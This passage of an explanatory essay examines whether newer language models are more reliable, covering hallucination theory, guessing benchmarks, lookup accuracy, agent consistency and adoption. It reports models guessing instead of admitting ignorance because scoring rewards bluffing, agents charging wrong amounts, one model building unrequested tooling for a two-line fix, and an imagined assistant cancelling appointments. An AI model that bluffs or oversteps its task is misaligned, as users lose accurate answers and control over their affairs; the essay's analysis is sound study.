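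Even for trivial questions, an AI search can be slower than searching by hand. In *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (a.k.a. Research Goblin) is good at search* (2025), a discussion of the September post, one reader repeated Willison's question about whether Wikipedia had started with text from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He estimated that an ordinary search took him about a minute and ChatGPT nearly three, not counting the time to read and verify its answer. Willison suggested that he try the hardest of the examples rather than the easiest. Another reader had done something similar with Deep Research, describing obscure things he half remembered and had never managed to identify, even with help from a Reddit forum. It found four of them within an hour. He could recognize a right answer on sight, so he would have needed only a few seconds to reject a wrong one.

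## Have later models become more reliable and more useful?

When Evans called error rates a fundamental property of LLMs "as far as we know", he thought no theory could predict whether they would disappear. That September, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) published a partial theory of where the errors come from. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces hallucinations to two causes, one of which developers can partly control.

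### Why models guess

Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season.

Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, when a model learns the patterns of language from a huge collection of text. Producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them, because a model that writes can also serve as a judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a high enough probability, and rejects it otherwise. A model that would judge badly must therefore also write badly. For a model fresh from pretraining, Kalai and colleagues prove that

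error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The misjudgement rate is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly when half are valid and half are random errors. V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and is normally small after pretraining.

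No pattern in the training text reveals a stranger's birthday, so models often misjudge birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

A finished product could still avoid false answers, because a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations, and Kalai and his co-authors blame the usual tests for those that remain. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai's team examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

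They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only when p is above t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and bluffing no longer pays.

This bears on Evans's argument because it separates how much a model knows from whether it admits what it doesn't know, and developers can change how they reward the admission. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than declining to answer whenever the search fails. The theory doesn't cover questions whose meaning is unclear. Kalai and his co-authors give the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, which closely resembles Evans's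 problem with the word "adoption".

Other researchers are more pessimistic. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can be free of hallucinations across all possible inputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise argues that some hallucination is guaranteed, and that the way models are scored makes it worse. But a result about all possible inputs doesn't establish how often models get the questions people actually ask wrong. A model could still be right 99.99% of the time, a possibility Evans had allowed for.

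### How often do they guess now?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions scored to reward right answers, penalize wrong ones and do neither for refusals. Its "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model guessed instead of declining to answer. The figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much work the model does before it answers.

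| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The name is misleading, because 59% is not the share of Astra's answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 hard questions correctly. One guesses on 59% of the other 40 and gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of all its answers are wrong. The other guesses on 4% of them and gives one or two wrong answers, which is less than 3% of its total. The second model is far easier to trust, even though both have the same accuracy.

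Models have improved on this test overall. When it launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero on a scale from −100 to 100, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, though the firm had revised the test by then. During 2026 the highest accuracy rose from 57% to 67%.

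Willingness to abstain hasn't risen in the same way. The newest model in the table guesses the most. Claude declined to answer Evans's elevator question in January 2025, but Opus 5.5 guesses on half the questions it can't get right. A low guessing rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a model can achieve one by declining nearly everything. On the leaderboard where Astra scored 44, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. Still, Google's figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a capable LLM must guess when it doesn't know the answer.

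### Can they find an exact figure?

AA-Omniscience tests a model's recall, whereas Evans's main complaint was about looking things up. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) reports a test similar to his elevator question, repeated for many occupations. OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 for the mean US wage in each occupation in 2024, told it to use an official source, and compared its answers with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures. The average error was $101, or 0.1%, and 99.8% of the numbers it gave were within 10% of the official figure.

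At that rate, 96% of tables with twenty such figures would contain no error larger than 10%. This is far better than anything Evans saw in early 2025. But the share within 20% was also 99.8%, which suggests that the few bad answers were off by more than 20%. OpenAI doesn't say how many answers were exact, or whether anything in the bad ones would have warned a user.

The prompt also specified the country, year, measure and kind of source, so the model didn't have to interpret "pay". Evans had wanted Deep Research to make many of these choices itself. Only 10.5% of the messages about wages that OpenAI sampled from ChatGPT were general questions about an occupation or career. People asked more often about a specific role, and OpenAI expects local and employer-specific pay to be harder to get right.

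Voting rules are another subject with right answers and users who mostly aren't experts. NPR (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. In October 2026, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the web. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Voters can check a chatbot's answer on an official website, but they could also use that website without asking the chatbot first.

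Long documents remain difficult too. In GDP.pdf, a test by Surge AI, models answer professional questions about 100 PDFs with 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion experts set for it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of the tasks.

Answers can be mostly right even when the figure is this low. There are 1,275 criteria, and if each PDF had one task with an equal share of them, a model with an independent chance of about 92% of meeting each criterion would pass a third of the tasks. That 92% is close to the 91% in Evans's example of an improvement that wouldn't help him.

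### Does a model get the same task right twice?

All these tests report averages, which don't show whether a model that succeeded today will succeed tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, running each model five times on every task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had verified from τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

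If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Rabanser and his co-authors combined it with measures of how well models handled changes, such as a reworded request, and how well their confidence matched their results, to get an overall reliability score. Over 24 months, that score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

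Their measure of consistency differs somewhat from what users mean by reliability. Five failures out of five score 1, just as five successes do, so a model that goes from always failing at a task to succeeding four times in five becomes less consistent by this measure but more useful. The researchers wanted a measure that didn't simply follow accuracy, so a flat line on their chart doesn't mean that users gained nothing. They also tested the models on only two benchmarks, with one way of running them on each.

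The findings about confidence are more directly relevant to Evans's argument. Recent models are better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But a model that is right 80% of the time overall can be well calibrated by reporting 80% for every answer, which doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. To help with that, the model has to report higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Models have generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent ones got worse.

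Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. In the customer-service tasks, models most often broke the rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Work that clients accept, and a proof that a computer checked

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

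This is the strongest evidence here that better models are more useful, because the test requires finished work. A client still has to find out which projects failed. If failed projects have to be redone from scratch, trying the agent first saves time on average only when checking its work, as a share of the time the job would take by hand, is below the agent's success rate. That limit was 2.5% in October 2025 and had risen to 41% by November 2026. For this kind of work, an agent can become worth trying well before it succeeds every time.

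Mathematics is an example of a field where a model's work can be checked with almost no effort. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

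Lean is deterministic and accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it doesn't matter how many bad attempts the model made or whether it "understands" quantum computing. A probabilistic system can therefore produce a result that is exactly right, if something else can verify it. This counts against Evans's remark that the models "don't do 'right'", but it fits his explanation of why they suit programming. No program like Lean can check whether a figure for iPhones in Japan is the one a client needs.

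### Evans turns to adoption

In May 2025, in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, Evans asked a different question, whether ChatGPT was really working for someone who opened it once a week. He noted that OpenAI boasted of its weekly users rather than its daily ones.

He developed the point in February 2026 in *How will OpenAI compete?* ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only 5% of them paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. OpenAI described a "capability gap" between what the models could do and what people did with them. Evans thought the phrase was a way to avoid admitting that the company lacked product-market fit. If people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT this week, he argued, it isn't obvious that a better model will change that. They may be stuck in front of a blank screen, or a chatbot may be the wrong product for what they need.

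Evans reads too much into the message count when he suggests that these people use ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most. Someone who sends two messages every day sends 730 a year and is still in that 80%. The count does show that few people use ChatGPT all day, as a programmer might.

Evans still took errors into account in Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), from the same month, where he asked of any task whether it is "easier to check it than to make". A marketing team can generate 500 images and pick out 50 good ones, because seeing that a cat has six legs takes much less work than drawing a realistic cat. He put software development and marketing first, as he had a year earlier. He also imagined asking an AI assistant to tidy up a picture of the day's calendar because the names didn't fit, only for it to cancel the appointments.

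Evans (2026) told audiences in a May presentation that models are very similar "for most general and consumer use". By September his focus had moved further from the models themselves. In *AI, tools and transformation*, Evans (2026) disputes the idea that everyone will now ask AI to make whatever software they need. He writes that a great divorce lawyer thinks about clients and cases all day, not about what software for lawyers could do. The hard part is knowing that a tool is needed and what it should do, and cheaper code doesn't help with either. Even someone with a good idea for handling a company's bills can't change how 500 people in five departments handle them without a purchase, a decision and an 18-month sales process.

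Evans's emphasis moved from error to adoption, although he kept the test of whether work is easy to check. The adoption argument would apply even to a model that never made a mistake, since a perfect answer doesn't help someone who hasn't thought of the question. It also makes a weaker case against better models, because the obstacles are habits, products and company procedures, which can all change while the model stays the same.

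The two problems may be more closely linked than Evans suggests. Rabanser and his co-authors cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking. This doesn't prove that errors keep people from using ChatGPT every day. But someone who has noticed a few mistakes has a reason not to use it for the next task, and that person looks the same on a usage chart as someone who can't think of a use for it.

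### When is a model good enough?

The machine learning researcher Colin Raffel has a similar doubt, based on the cost of progress. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) compares LLMs to airliners. Planes got faster and larger until the Boeing 747, and sixty years later they still look much like it, because crossing the Atlantic in half the time wasn't worth the price and noise of supersonic flight. Raffel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training leading models rises about fivefold each year. He asks whether people who want a taco recipe need a model that can solve open problems in mathematics.

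One of Raffel's examples comes from Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small fault in a user interface. Fable built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better. He would rather see developers shrink models that are already good enough. He points to reports that, as coding agents, small open models running on home computers now approach the best closed models of late 2025.

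OpenAI, by contrast, plans to use advertising to pay for giving free users the newest and most expensive models, as Evans describes it, in the hope that they would then use ChatGPT more. The best case for further gains comes from tasks harder than recipes. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as two other leading models from the same autumn, but still failed on more than half of the projects. The best model on GDP.pdf failed on two-thirds of the tasks. Raffel's doubts are mainly about areas where models are already quite helpful, and these tasks aren't in those areas.

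A given level of performance also becomes cheaper over time. Raffel cites another Epoch AI estimate, that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth after two years. A model that costs too much for a small firm's paperwork in 2026 may be affordable in 2028, as long as somebody has first paid to reach that level.
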